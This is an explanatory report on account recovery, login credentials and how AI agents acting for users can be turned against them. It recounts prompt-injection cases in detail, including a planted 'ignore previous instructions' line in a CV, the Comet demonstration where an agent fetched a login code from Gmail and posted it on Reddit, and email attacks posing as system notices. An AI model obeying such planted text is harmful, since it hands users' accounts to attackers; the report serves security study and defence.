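# Account Recovery and Login Credentials When AI Agents Act for Users

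## How accounts are opened and recovered, and how agents get access

Account recovery is how someone who can no longer log in to an online account regains access. Usually the service sends a link or short code to an email address or phone number the account holder gave earlier, and anyone who has that link or code can set a new password. Many services also send a code during ordinary logins. Until recently, only the owner of the mailbox or phone read these messages, except when a family member or thief had access.

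A delegated agent is an AI system that acts on a person's accounts on their behalf. In the autumn of 2026, the large AI companies were competing to offer one as a personal assistant. OpenAI unveiled its Dots in September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. In October, Anthropic opened a waitlist for a rival, as reported in *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (Bonifacic, 2026). Such an assistant is most useful when it can read its owner's email and get into their accounts, and services send the messages that open accounts by email.

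### One account, from sign-up to a forgotten password

To open an account at an online shop, a customer enters her email address, chooses a password, and clicks a link that the shop emails her. *Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021), a guide for engineers who build login systems, describes the same email step at the discussion site Reddit. The click confirms that she can read mail at that address but not who she is, which most shops never learn.

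The next day she logs in. Her password is an authenticator, which is anything a person has or knows that proves to a service who is logging in. The shop then asks for a one-time code, a short secret that works once and only briefly. The code may come by text message, or an app on her phone may compute it from the time and a secret key. The shop holds the same key, so it can do the same computation and compare the results. In both cases, the shop takes a correct code as evidence that she has her phone with her.

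The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes detailed rules for logins to federal services. The rules are also a useful benchmark for other services, such as shops, that need not follow them. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* bars sending login codes by email but allows emailed codes for confirming an address or recovering an account after a lockout.

Logging in starts a session, during which she stays logged in. The shop's server gives her browser a cookie containing a random string, and the browser sends the string back with every request so that she doesn't have to retype her password on each page. NIST's *Session Management* says that cookies "are not authenticators", only short-term secrets for the length of a session. But anyone who has a copy of an ordinary session cookie can use the account without the password or the code. The copy works until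 she logs out or the shop ends the session, either after a period of inactivity or at a fixed time limit.

Some months later she has forgotten the password. She clicks the link for that and types her email address. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers, sets out what the shop should do next:

1. Show the same message whether or not an account exists under that address, so that strangers cannot use the form to find out who shops there.
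2. Generate a long random token, store it against her account and email her a web address that contains it. This is the reset link.
3. When she opens the link, check the token and let her type a new password twice.
4. Cancel the token, email her to say that the password has changed, and have her log in the usual way.

Anyone can start this process, because it takes an email address and no secret. Its security therefore depends entirely on the token. Presenting the token shows only that someone could open the message, although OWASP describes the user who does so as having "proved their identity". Saxe groups emailed codes, login links and recovery codes together as bearer tokens and compares them to paper concert tickets, which admit whoever carries them. They also take on the risks of the medium that delivers them, and he notes that the service cannot remove those risks. For example, a shop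 cannot tell whether a stranger is reading a customer's email.

Saxe's main rule is that recovery must be at least as hard to get through as the normal login, since otherwise people will use recovery as the login. He did this himself with an online portal through which his family held shares. Every year he couldn't remember the password, so he got in to collect the tax forms by giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. The portal never made him set a new password or notified the account holder.

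Emailed links are one method of recovery. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also provide for codes that the user saved at sign-up, codes sent to a trusted friend or relative, and a repeat of the original identity check. NIST defines recovery narrowly. If the customer can still log in with another authenticator, it treats replacing a password as adding a new authenticator, whereas Saxe counts forgotten passwords as recovery too. NIST requires a notice to the account holder after any recovery. If the only contact on file, apart from a postal address, is the address that received the recovery code, a notice must also go by post. This is sensible because someone who can steal a code from a mailbox can usually delete the warning too.

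### What each credential lets its holder do

The customer might have avoided the forgotten password by using a passkey, a cryptographic login key that works at only one website. OpenAI's *Passkeys to secure your OpenAI account* explains that a passkey is stored on a phone, computer or small hardware security key, and that the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face, PIN or touch. To log her in, the shop sends a random challenge, her device signs it with the passkey, and the shop checks the signature. She types nothing that a fake site could collect. NIST classifies passwords, one-time codes and printed recovery codes as not resistant to phishing, which tricks people into entering their secrets in the wrong place.

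An OAuth grant is a user's permission for one program to use their account at another service without the password. For example, a budgeting program sends a user to her mail provider, which shows her the actions the program would be allowed to perform, called the scope. If she agrees, the provider issues the program an access token, a secret the program sends with each request.

The time limits below are NIST's ceilings where it sets them. Commercial services choose their own.

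| Credential | Who issues it | How long it lasts | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user chooses it | Until the user changes it | Log in, alone or together with a second check |
| One-time code | The service sends it, or the user's app computes it | One use; at most 10 minutes if sent, while an app moves to a new code at least every two minutes (NIST) | Complete one login or confirm one change |
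| Session cookie | The service, right after login | Until logout or a time limit | Use the account as the logged-in user |
| Reset link | The service, when anyone enters the account's address | One use; at most 24 hours by email, 10 minutes by text (NIST) | Set a new password |
| Saved recovery code | The service, usually at sign-up | Until the user spends or replaces it | Regain the account after losing an authenticator |
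| Passkey | The user's device creates it | Until the user or the service removes it | Log in at one website, after unlocking the device |
| OAuth grant | The service, after the user agrees | Until it expires or someone withdraws it, possibly long after the user has left (NIST) | Perform the actions in its scope |

### Four ways an agent reaches an account

The most direct way to give an agent access is through the user's own browser. Anthropic's extension Claude in Chrome reads pages, clicks, types and works across several tabs at once. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, it has built-in knowledge of how to navigate Gmail and can repeat a task daily or weekly without a new request. The browser already holds session cookies for the sites its owner uses, so the agent can work in those accounts without a password. The extension also takes screenshots of the tabs it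 works in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. That would include a one-time code in a message displayed in one of those tabs.

Anthropic therefore recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a stricter option for the Atlas browser, a logged-out mode in which the agent uses none of the existing cookies. This is safer but much less useful, because the agent cannot do tasks that require a logged-in session, such as reordering last month's groceries. For tasks that need the user's existing profile and logins, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends a Chrome extension instead.

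OpenAI also runs a version of this on a remote computer, ChatGPT's cloud browser, which starts with none of the user's cookies. When a task reaches a login page, the agent pauses and the user types the password, and a one-time code if the site wants one, into a separate form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the model does not see the username or password, but the session stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. OpenAI added the login form on 25 August 2026, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* noted that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out logins of any kind shortly before. The article also noted that the cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. The cloud browser exposes fewer accounts than the user's own browser, because it holds only the logins she has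 made there. However, it leaves live sessions on a machine that she cannot see and that keeps working while her laptop is shut.

An agent can also get access through an OAuth grant, which "connected apps" in AI products usually use. The agent never holds the password and can do only what the grant's scope allows. OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser when the app supports the task. How much a grant exposes depends on the account. Permission to read a calendar reveals appointments, while permission to read mail ordinarily covers the whole mailbox, including reset links and codes, because mail providers don't separate those messages from the rest. The grant also works while the user is away, and NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present.

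A crude way to give an agent access is to tell it the password. The password-manager company 1Password (2026) calls this "a common shortcut" and warns that the agent may save a copy for next time, somewhere outside the user's control. 1Password has an interest in saying this, because it sells a product that avoids the problem, but AI companies give similar advice. OpenAI, for example, tells users never to paste passwords or security codes into the conversation. A password doesn't limit what the agent can do with the account, and on many sites anyone who has it can change the account's email address or the password itself. The user can revoke this access only by changing the password, both there and on every other account where she used it. If the site also requires a one-time code, she has to pass that on too or let the agent get it from her messages.

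The last possibility is to give the agent its own account. The user keeps her login private and shares particular things with the agent, such as a calendar or a folder, much as she would with a human assistant. The agent can reach only what she has shared, the service's records show which of them did what, and she can end the agent's access without changing her password. This option exposes the least of the four, but it requires a service that lets a second party act on a customer's account, and few shops do. Existing measures offer less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how ChatGPT's cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can verify that they come from ChatGPT. The signature identifies the company's software but doesn't establish what the customer has permitted, and the agent is still using her account.

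An agent can use more than one of these routes at once. ChatGPT may use a connected app, the cloud browser or both for a single request, so an agent that reads a user's email through a connected app may also be logged in to the shop that sends the email.

### Prompt injection

An agent that reads email and web pages reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. This is text planted in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in his CV to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model follows it.

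A human recruiter would not be fooled, because she knows that the request came from her employer and the CV from an applicant. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts what should come next. As a defence, developers insert markers called role tags, which label text as the developer's instruction, the user's request or outside material. But the model has to learn to treat text according to its tag, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that it often misidentifies where text came from. In the paper's experiments, the degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed.

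David C argues that prompt injection may never go away entirely, because language models have no internal distinction between commands and data. SQL injection looks similar, in that text a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command, but he argues that no such fix is available for language models. He prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, an older idea from computer security in which someone without privileges tricks a program that has them into using them on his behalf. An agent with access to a mailbox fits this description well, because anyone who knows the address can write to it.

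Anthropic reports that such attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its own tests of Claude in Chrome with Claude Opus 4.8, and adds that the risk is not zero. The tests combined attack techniques already known to be effective, and new ones may do better. Email also costs almost nothing to send. At a 0.08% success rate, ten thousand attempts would produce about eight successes, and one may be enough to take over an account if the agent gives away a reset link.

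### Who received the message?

At every stage in the life of the shop account, the shop sends something to the customer's mailbox or phone and infers that whoever returns it is the customer. This inference has never been perfect. Thieves get into mailboxes, and NIST's rules allow for a family phone that receives codes for several people. But unlike a thief, an agent doesn't have to break in if the customer has given it access to the mailbox, and it can open a reset link as easily as a newsletter.

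When the shop receives a valid reset token, it cannot tell from the token whether the customer opened the link herself or asked her agent to get her back into the account. A stranger may also have requested the reset and then sent her an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward the link. OpenAI warns users against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". Even without an attacker, an agent with those orders could approve an account change merely because it found a request to do so in a message. If receiving a message no longer shows that a person is there and agrees, services need other evidence. Until they have it, agents need to know what to do with the codes and links they receive.

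## Why one mailbox can open many accounts

The customer has given the same email address to dozens of services besides the shop, and most of them send their reset links there. Anyone who can read the mailbox can therefore get into those accounts, some of which give access to others. For example, her bank may not reset passwords by email, but she may store her bank password in a password manager that does. Finding out how far an agent's access extends requires following each of these chains.

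Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues (2019) argued that examining each account separately misses some weaknesses, because the way into an account is often another account. In *User account access graphs*, they introduced the first formal method for analysing all of a person's accounts together. It puts everything the person uses to log in into a single diagram, which a computer can then search.

### How an account access graph works

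The diagram has a node for each account, device and secret. An arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to open the second. If two arrows of the same colour lead into a node, a person needs both of the things they come from to open it. Arrows of different colours are alternative ways to open it. In symbols, the graph is G = (V, E, C), where V is the set of nodes, C is the set of colours, and E is a set of triples (u, v, c), each representing an arrow of colour c from u to v.

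*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phone that its owner can unlock with a fingerprint or a PIN. In its diagram, two arrows of one colour run from the locked phone and the fingerprint to the unlocked phone, and two arrows of another colour run from the locked phone and the PIN to the unlocked phone. One can also list the sets that suffice to unlock it: {locked phone, fingerprint} or {locked phone, PIN}.

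The same example has two nodes for the mail account. One represents full control, including the ability to change the password, and the other represents an open session, which may not allow password changes. An agent with permission to read mail has access closer to an open session, but that is enough to receive a reset link.

Given these lists, a short procedure finds everything that a party can open:

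1. Write down what the party holds at the start.
2. Look at every node not yet written down. If the party already holds all of one set that suffices to open it, add the node.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The procedure always ends because there are finitely many nodes and it never removes one. The result is the party's reachable set, which mathematicians call a closure. An agent could open everything in this set, though a well-behaved agent will leave nearly all of it alone. But if an attacker takes control of the agent through a planted instruction, the attacker could gain access to the whole set.

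### A worked example

Suppose the customer also has a password manager, a program that stores passwords behind one master password. She has memorized her mail password and keeps her shop and bank passwords in the manager. If she forgets the master password, the company that makes the manager lets her back in after she opens an emailed link and enters a texted code. Some managers encrypt their contents in a way that prevents the company from offering this.

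| Node | What suffices to open it |
|---|---|
| Mail reading | Mail password, or unlocked phone |
| Text messages | Unlocked phone |
| Shop account | Shop password, or mail reading |
| Password manager | Master password, or mail reading and text messages together |
| Shop password, bank password | Password manager |
| Bank account | Bank password and text messages together |

The user first lets an agent read her mail and nothing else. The agent can get into her shop account by requesting a reset link. It can't get into her password manager, which also requires a text message, or her bank account, which requires a text message and a password. Access to the shop account doesn't help it open either of these, so the agent can open only one account.

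Now she also lets the agent read her text messages, perhaps because her laptop displays them. The first round adds the shop and the password manager. The second adds the two passwords stored in the manager, and the third adds the bank, because the agent now has both the password and the texted code. Access to her text messages without her mail would not have opened any of these accounts. A user who judges each permission separately will therefore underestimate what she is granting, since a request to read text messages doesn't mention her bank.

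Suppose next that the shop stops sending reset links and gives her a printed recovery code, which she keeps in a drawer. An agent that reads only her mail can now open no other accounts. But an agent that also reads her texts can still get into all three accounts, because it finds the shop password in her password manager.

The table below starts from the agent that reads both mail and texts, and makes one change at a time.

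| Single change | Accounts the agent can still open |
|---|---|
| None | Shop, password manager, bank |
| The shop replaces emailed resets with a printed code | Shop, password manager, bank |
| The bank replaces the texted code with a passkey on a hardware key | Shop, password manager |
| The password manager stops accepting recovery by email and text | Shop |
| The customer withdraws access to text messages | Shop |
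| The customer withdraws access to mail | None |

Withdrawing the agent's access to mail most reduces the set of accounts it can reach, but then it can't help with her mail. If she wants it to keep both permissions, the best single change is to the password manager's recovery. After that, the printed code for the shop becomes worthwhile because it closes the last way in.

The ranking depends on details she may have forgotten. In the 2022 example, the mail account accepts a texted code for recovery. If hers does too, an agent with access only to her texts can use a code to get into the mailbox, then the shop and the password manager, and finally the bank. Withdrawing the agent's access to her mail would then achieve nothing, because the agent could regain it the same way. She would do better to withdraw its access to her texts.

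### The weakest way in

In the example, mail and text messages together are enough to open the bank account, even though the login page asks for a password and a texted code. The unlocked phone alone is also enough, since it provides both mail and texts. Hammann and colleagues call a smallest set that is enough to open an account, directly or through a chain, an access set. Someone who looked only at the login page would miss both of these access sets.

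In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) base a calculation on the argument that a login is only as strong as its weakest recovery path. They rate passwords and PINs low, texted codes and code-generating apps medium, and hardware security keys high. If a login requires several methods together, it gets the highest rating among them, because an intruder must obtain them all. If any one method is enough, it gets the lowest, because an intruder will choose the easiest. A password combined with a security key therefore rates high, but adding a poorly protected recovery mailbox lowers the account's rating to low. The scale is crude, since two medium methods together rate no higher than one, but it explains why buying a security key may change little where recovery is weak.

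The weakest path into an account also depends on who is trying to get in. Hammann and colleagues say that an account has a backdoor if a particular attacker can get in with the help of a recovery method but not through the normal login alone. They test for four attackers: one who can intercept text messages, one who has stolen passwords, one who can guess weak secrets such as security answers, and one who has stolen a device. A texted code is a poor defence against criminals who persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to their own SIM card, but it will stop an agent that reads only mail. For an agent, the weak path is the one that requires only things it already has, so a general ranking of login methods doesn't identify it.

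Someone's account can also be vulnerable through another person. The University of Birmingham's *Researchers unveil new way to counter mobile phone ‘account takeover’ attacks* describes a researcher who used this method to analyse his own devices. He had secured them as well as he could, but he shared an iCloud account with his wife, and her chain of connections was not secure. An agent working for one member of a household could likewise have a route into another member's accounts.

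### How many websites accept email alone

The practical danger depends on how many services will reset a password for anyone who can open the reset email. In *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, Li, Chen and colleagues manually examined the 500 websites with the most traffic in 2017. They created accounts at 245 and found a recovery process at 239 of those. At 213 of the 239 (89.1%), access to the registered mailbox was enough to reset the password.

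A new password doesn't always get an intruder in, so the researchers also estimated how many sites would admit someone who had access only to the mailbox. Twelve sites dropped out because they required a username that the intruder could not learn from the mail. To find sites that react to unusual logins, the researchers logged in from the same computer every day for a week. Three weeks later they tried again from what appeared to be another country, with a different browser and no cookies. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or required a further check. After both deductions, 194 sites remained, or 81.1%. The researchers assumed that optional second factors were off, the default at all 35 sites that offered them, so a user who turned them on would have been better protected.

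These figures are weak evidence about banks. The sample included six financial sites, none of which would reset a password by email alone, and it left out most online banks because outsiders can't open accounts there. Online shops were much less strict. At eBay, someone logged in to an account could change the delivery address without another check, while Amazon asked for the full payment details again for a new address.

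When Li and colleagues repeated the survey in April 2019, 198 of the 239 sites had not changed their recovery process, and the number that accepted email alone had grown. That evidence is also old. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) created accounts at 111 leading websites between September 2024 and February 2025. They did not count the sites that accept email alone, so their work cannot show whether the 89% still holds, but they did examine what happens after a reset. Of the 109 reset processes they examined, 51 automatically logged in whoever had opened the reset link. Another 45 sent no notice that the password had changed. Only seven announced that they would end all existing sessions.

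Li and colleagues proposed that the mail provider require a further check, such as a texted code, before opening a reset email. In the worked example, this would stop an agent that reads only mail from opening the shop account, but not one that also reads texts. With this check, one company could protect a customer's accounts at hundreds of websites without waiting for each site to act.

### What people's own accounts look like

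Users choose which recovery methods to set up from those each website offers. Hammann and colleagues drew the graphs of 20 people during interviews in February and March 2020. The participants, aged 19 to 40, were recruited through an online research platform and posters at two university campuses, so they don't represent the public. Each described 30 to 59 accounts, devices and secrets. The true numbers were probably higher, because the interviewer didn't try to list every account.

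To find the most important node in each graph, the researchers counted how often each node appeared in the access sets of the others. A node scored one point if it was enough by itself, half a point if one other node was also required, a third if two others were, and so on. The most important node was a device for 14 of the 20 people, and for eight of those 14 it was the phone. All but two people used text messages as a second factor or for recovery. Almost half let their phones show incoming messages on the lock screen, where anyone who picked up the phone could read a code.

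Seven people had accounts whose recovery links formed a circle, such as two mailboxes that were each the recovery address for the other. There were nine such circles, and in five of them, access to any one account was enough to open all the rest. A user might give an agent a less important mailbox to keep the agent out of her main one, but this separation fails if the lesser mailbox is the recovery address for the main one.

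None of the participants fully understood their own set-up. One was surprised at how much depended on a single email account. An agent might understand the set-up better than its user does, because the mailbox contains welcome messages and receipts from services she has forgotten. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes to build a person's account access graph automatically from sources that include their email archive. The graph would help a user close unsafe routes into her accounts, but an intruder could search the same archive for accounts to open.

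In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka ran a larger but less detailed study of 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Participants looked up their own security settings and reported them. Among the Google users, 68% had switched on a second factor and 80% had a recovery email address, so many had made the normal login harder while also having a way around it. In 2015, Petsas and colleagues had found less than 7% with a second factor and 17% with a recovery email, though they used a different method.

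No Google account in the survey received a high rating, and most received a low one, mainly because of recovery email. The researchers did not know how well people protected their recovery mailboxes, so they rated them all low, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Most Apple accounts received a medium rating, probably because an Apple device automatically becomes a second factor when its owner signs in.

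Removing recovery methods makes it easier for people to lock themselves out of their accounts. In the same survey, ten Google users and 17 Apple users could have lost their accounts by losing one item, which was a phone in 26 of the 27 cases. One of Hammann's interviewees had lost a phone number after moving between countries and could not get into either of two mailboxes for 30 days. Radomirović (2025) notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that some combinations of links between accounts make takeovers possible, while the absence of others has locked people out. If the customer in the worked example switches off email and text recovery for her password manager and then forgets the master password, she loses everything stored there. With a printed recovery code in a drawer, she can still recover the manager, and the agent can't read the code.

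### What the graph leaves out

An agent may be able to reach more than the graph shows. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) points out that personal information found in one account can serve as a credential for another. For example, a shop's account page may show the address and phone number that a different company's helpdesk asks callers to confirm. The basic graph also describes only a single moment. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends it to cover changes as users or attackers add and remove credentials. An attacker who gets into an account might, for example, add his own recovery address, which could let him back in after the user has dismissed the agent.

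More often the graph will overstate what a party can reach, because some services, besides checking credentials, compare the device and location with those of earlier logins and ask for more evidence when something looks unusual. Li and colleagues tested for these checks at login, and Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) tested for them during recovery in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*

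Of the services tested in experiments between October 2021 and March 2022, Google had the strictest checks. In one experiment, the tester could receive texted codes for an account but acted as if he could not open its mail. When he used a browser that had logged in to the account before, Google let him register a new email address and sent a reset message there after 48 hours. During the wait, Google notified the account holder, who could stop the process. The same attempt failed from an unfamiliar browser. After one failed attempt, Google's message advised using a familiar device and Wi-Fi network.

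The other four services did much less. In December 2022 and January 2023 the researchers logged in to test accounts more than 20 times from the same browser and location to establish a normal login pattern. They then tried to recover the accounts through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. LinkedIn added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Amazon sometimes showed one, but not consistently for unusual attempts. Dropbox and the games shop GOG treated the suspicious attempt like any other. A CAPTCHA makes mass attacks harder, but it won't keep out a determined person who already has access to the mailbox. The simple graph was therefore nearly accurate for basic accounts at these four services.

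Even Google's stricter checks establish only that the device and network belong to the customer, which is true when an agent runs in her browser at home. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note that neither the internet address nor the browser's description of itself distinguishes such an agent from a person. They had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study, and compared them with 56 students doing the same tasks. Bot detection from Cloudflare, a website security company, caught one of the seven agents.

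That experiment tested agent detection in general and did not include account recovery, so it doesn't prove that a local agent would pass Google's recovery checks. But cookies and internet addresses would provide little evidence of a local agent. An agent in a cloud browser is more likely to look suspicious because it connects from an unfamiliar machine. A stranger would also be more likely to look suspicious if he persuaded an agent to forward a reset link and then opened it on his own computer. Location checks therefore give the least protection when the agent opens the link itself, in the browser where the customer normally logs in.

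Wang and colleagues trained a program to tell agents from people by their behavior and browser characteristics, and it identified all seven agents. Some agents, for example, pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Services could add a similar test to account recovery, although the researchers warn that future agents may behave more like people.

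## Reset links and one-time codes in a mailbox the agent can read

Few services check the device or behaviour of someone recovering an account. Most rely on the emailed link or code, which shows only that someone could read the mailbox. If an agent also reads the customer's mail, a correct code doesn't show that she was present or knew about the request.

An attacker can fill in the shop's form and choose the new password himself, so he needs the mailbox only for the code. A code usually works only on the page where someone requested it, so an agent would have to pass it to him. A reset link usually works in any browser, so he could also take over the account by persuading the agent to open the link and set a password he knows.

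### Anyone can request a reset

Because a reset request requires no secret, an outsider can choose when the message arrives. On 1 September 2026, users of the social network X began reporting reset emails and codes they had not requested. Arntz (2026), in *X Money rollout linked to password-reset attacks*, writes that the pattern fits attackers submitting requests in bulk. X had just made its payments service, X Money, widely available, and one of its engineers said attackers appeared to think this would help them get into accounts. X has not confirmed a link between the rollout and the requests, and Instagram users had received a similar flood of messages earlier in the year.

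X found no evidence of a breach or a successful takeover. IntelFusions' *X blames password reset flood on payments launch* (2026) calls the wave a probe rather than a compromise, because completing a reset requires control of the account's inbox or phone number. But if an agent also reads the mailbox, an attacker may be able to complete the reset by manipulating the agent. He knows roughly when the code arrived, so he can send the agent instructions while the code is still valid. Emailed reset links give him more time. NIST's rules let them last up to 24 hours, so even an agent that reads mail once a day could find one that still works.

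A flood of reset messages can do harm even if nobody completes a reset. Euronews' *X's new payments app X Money hit by mass hacking attempt* (2026) reported X's warning that the messages might be part of a wider phishing attempt. Arntz adds that the volume can bury more important security notices. An agent told to clear out repetitive mail could make this worse by archiving a notice its user needed to see.

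X offers a password reset protection setting that requires more account information, such as the email address or phone number, before X sends a reset link or code. This stops strangers who know only the username, but not anyone who knows the email address, which most people give out freely.

### The Comet demonstration

In August 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how an agent could request a code and give it away. They described an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. The user opened a Reddit page that had hidden instructions in a comment and asked Comet to summarise it. Comet passed the page's text to its language model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the instructions.

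After the user asked for the summary, the agent looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and had Perplexity send a login code there. It read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and code in a public Reddit reply, all without further action by the user. The attacker could use the address and code to log in to the Perplexity account.

This attacker didn't have to know who the victim was or time anything, because the agent supplied the address and requested the code itself. Anyone who summarised that page in Comet while logged in to Perplexity and Gmail could have been a victim. The code was for an ordinary login rather than a password reset, but it was enough to get in without a password, so the result was much the same.

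Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the problem, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later added that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications, who disagreed: "This vulnerability is fixed." Two months after the August fix, Brave found that planted instructions could also reach Comet through screenshots.

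Brave was building a competing browser agent, so it had a reason to publicise Comet's faults, but Perplexity accepted the original report and worked with Brave on the repair. The two companies may also have meant different things by a fix. Perplexity could have blocked the sequence Brave demonstrated while leaving other versions of the attack open.

Brave proposed that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the contents of a page. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post responding to Brave's, Willison (2025) objected that nobody had shown a convincing way to do this. He suspected that "the entire concept of an agentic browser extension is fatally flawed". Brave also proposed that browsers keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing, a measure that depends less on the model's judgment. An agent summarising a Reddit page would then have no access to the user's mail,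 and in the demonstration this would have stopped the agent at Gmail.

### Why the browser's own rules don't stop the agent

Browsers already have a rule that prevents one website from reading another, called the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of the scheme at the start of its web address (such as https), the host name and the port number, which identifies a connection point on the server. For a page w, this is written:

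o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

A script is a small program that a web page runs in the visitor's browser. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read data from another page only if both pages have the same origin (protocol, domain and port), unless the other page's site explicitly allows more. If a user has her webmail open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the policy prevents the malicious page's script from reading her mail.

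The same-origin policy restricts scripts but lets a user copy a code from her mail and paste it into a shop's page. A browser agent can do the same. It sees the text or image of each page and can click and type in any of them, so it can carry information between sites without any script breaking the policy. A malicious page that can't read the user's mail itself may still get the agent to read it.

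Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built a page that displayed a second website inside a frame. The page instructed the agent to include the framed site's contents when the user asked for a summary, and to enter that summary in a form that sent it to the attacker. The attack worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Comet also gave their agents enough access for the attack to work if the agent followed the planted instructions. The researchers concluded that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

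This attack works only if the second site lets other pages display it in a frame and accepts the user's cookies there, which many sensitive sites may not do. But an agent that can open a new tab, as Comet's did, doesn't need a frame to read mail.

Brave's assistant, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI mode had stronger protection because their agents could do less. The most restrictive designs give the agent only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Microsoft partly funded the research, but the explanation for Edge's result also applies to Brave and Firefox. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity and OpenAI declined the researchers' report, and there is no clear way to solve the problem without limiting what the browsers can do. In January, the security company Trail of Bits had recommended that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents (*Lack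 of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Roesner and Kohlbrenner mostly examined what an agent could do after obeying planted text. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obey it. The researchers built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private information, including email. An agent first did a harmless task on one of these sites, then another on a site where an attacker had planted instructions. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted into the second site.

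Atlas leaked information from the email site in 12 of 15 runs, and Comet did so in 31 of 45 runs across three language models. When the researchers removed the planted instructions from the second site, the agents leaked nothing. The samples were small because the researchers had to operate both browsers by hand, and the mail was synthetic, but the results suggest that a code the agent reads for one task could leak during the next one.

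Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, into an open-source browser. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the label over to any text the agent produces from it. If the agent is about to write labelled information into a page from another origin, the browser stops and prompts the user. SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in their tests and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%.

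In the Comet demonstration, a check like this would have asked the user whether to post her login code on Reddit, which most people would refuse. It would help less with an emailed reset link, because the agent can open the link and type in a password an attacker chose, without copying anything from the mail into a form.

### Attacks that arrive by email

The attack on Comet required the user to visit a particular page, but an attacker can reach an email agent with only its user's address. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who could only send email, with no password and no control over the agent or the mail server.

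The researchers first tried simple emails telling the agent to ignore its task and do something else. These succeeded in only about 5% to 8% of trials. They then wrote emails that imitated technical notices from the mail system and presented the harmful action as a repair the agent had to finish before continuing its task. They tested these emails on agents built with four software frameworks and six language models. The attacks had four kinds of goal: stealing private mail, sending phishing messages to the user's contacts, giving the user false information, and deleting mail or filling the mailbox with junk drafts.

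Of 480 trials, 353 (74%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Trials aimed at stealing private mail, the goal closest to stealing a code, succeeded 77% of the time. Four popular spam and phishing detectors each flagged fewer than one in ten of the emails.

The researchers then tested 63 email agents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share software and AI models. They planted a fictitious billing email in a test mailbox and tried to make the agent send it to them. They repeated each attack until it worked, and every attack eventually succeeded across 870 combinations of agent, language model and mail service. On Gmail, 378 successes took 696 attempts, a success rate of about 54% per attempt. That rate gives users little protection, because an attacker can easily send another email.

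It is less clear how far the results apply to login codes and to other agents. A billing email is easier to pass off as harmless than a security code, so an agent that forwards billing emails might refuse to forward codes. The 63 programs also don't represent the assistants that large AI companies sell. Anthropic reported that under 0.08% of attacks on Claude in Chrome succeeded. It tested a newer model inside a product with its own defences, but it used known attack techniques, whereas Wu and colleagues developed a new one.

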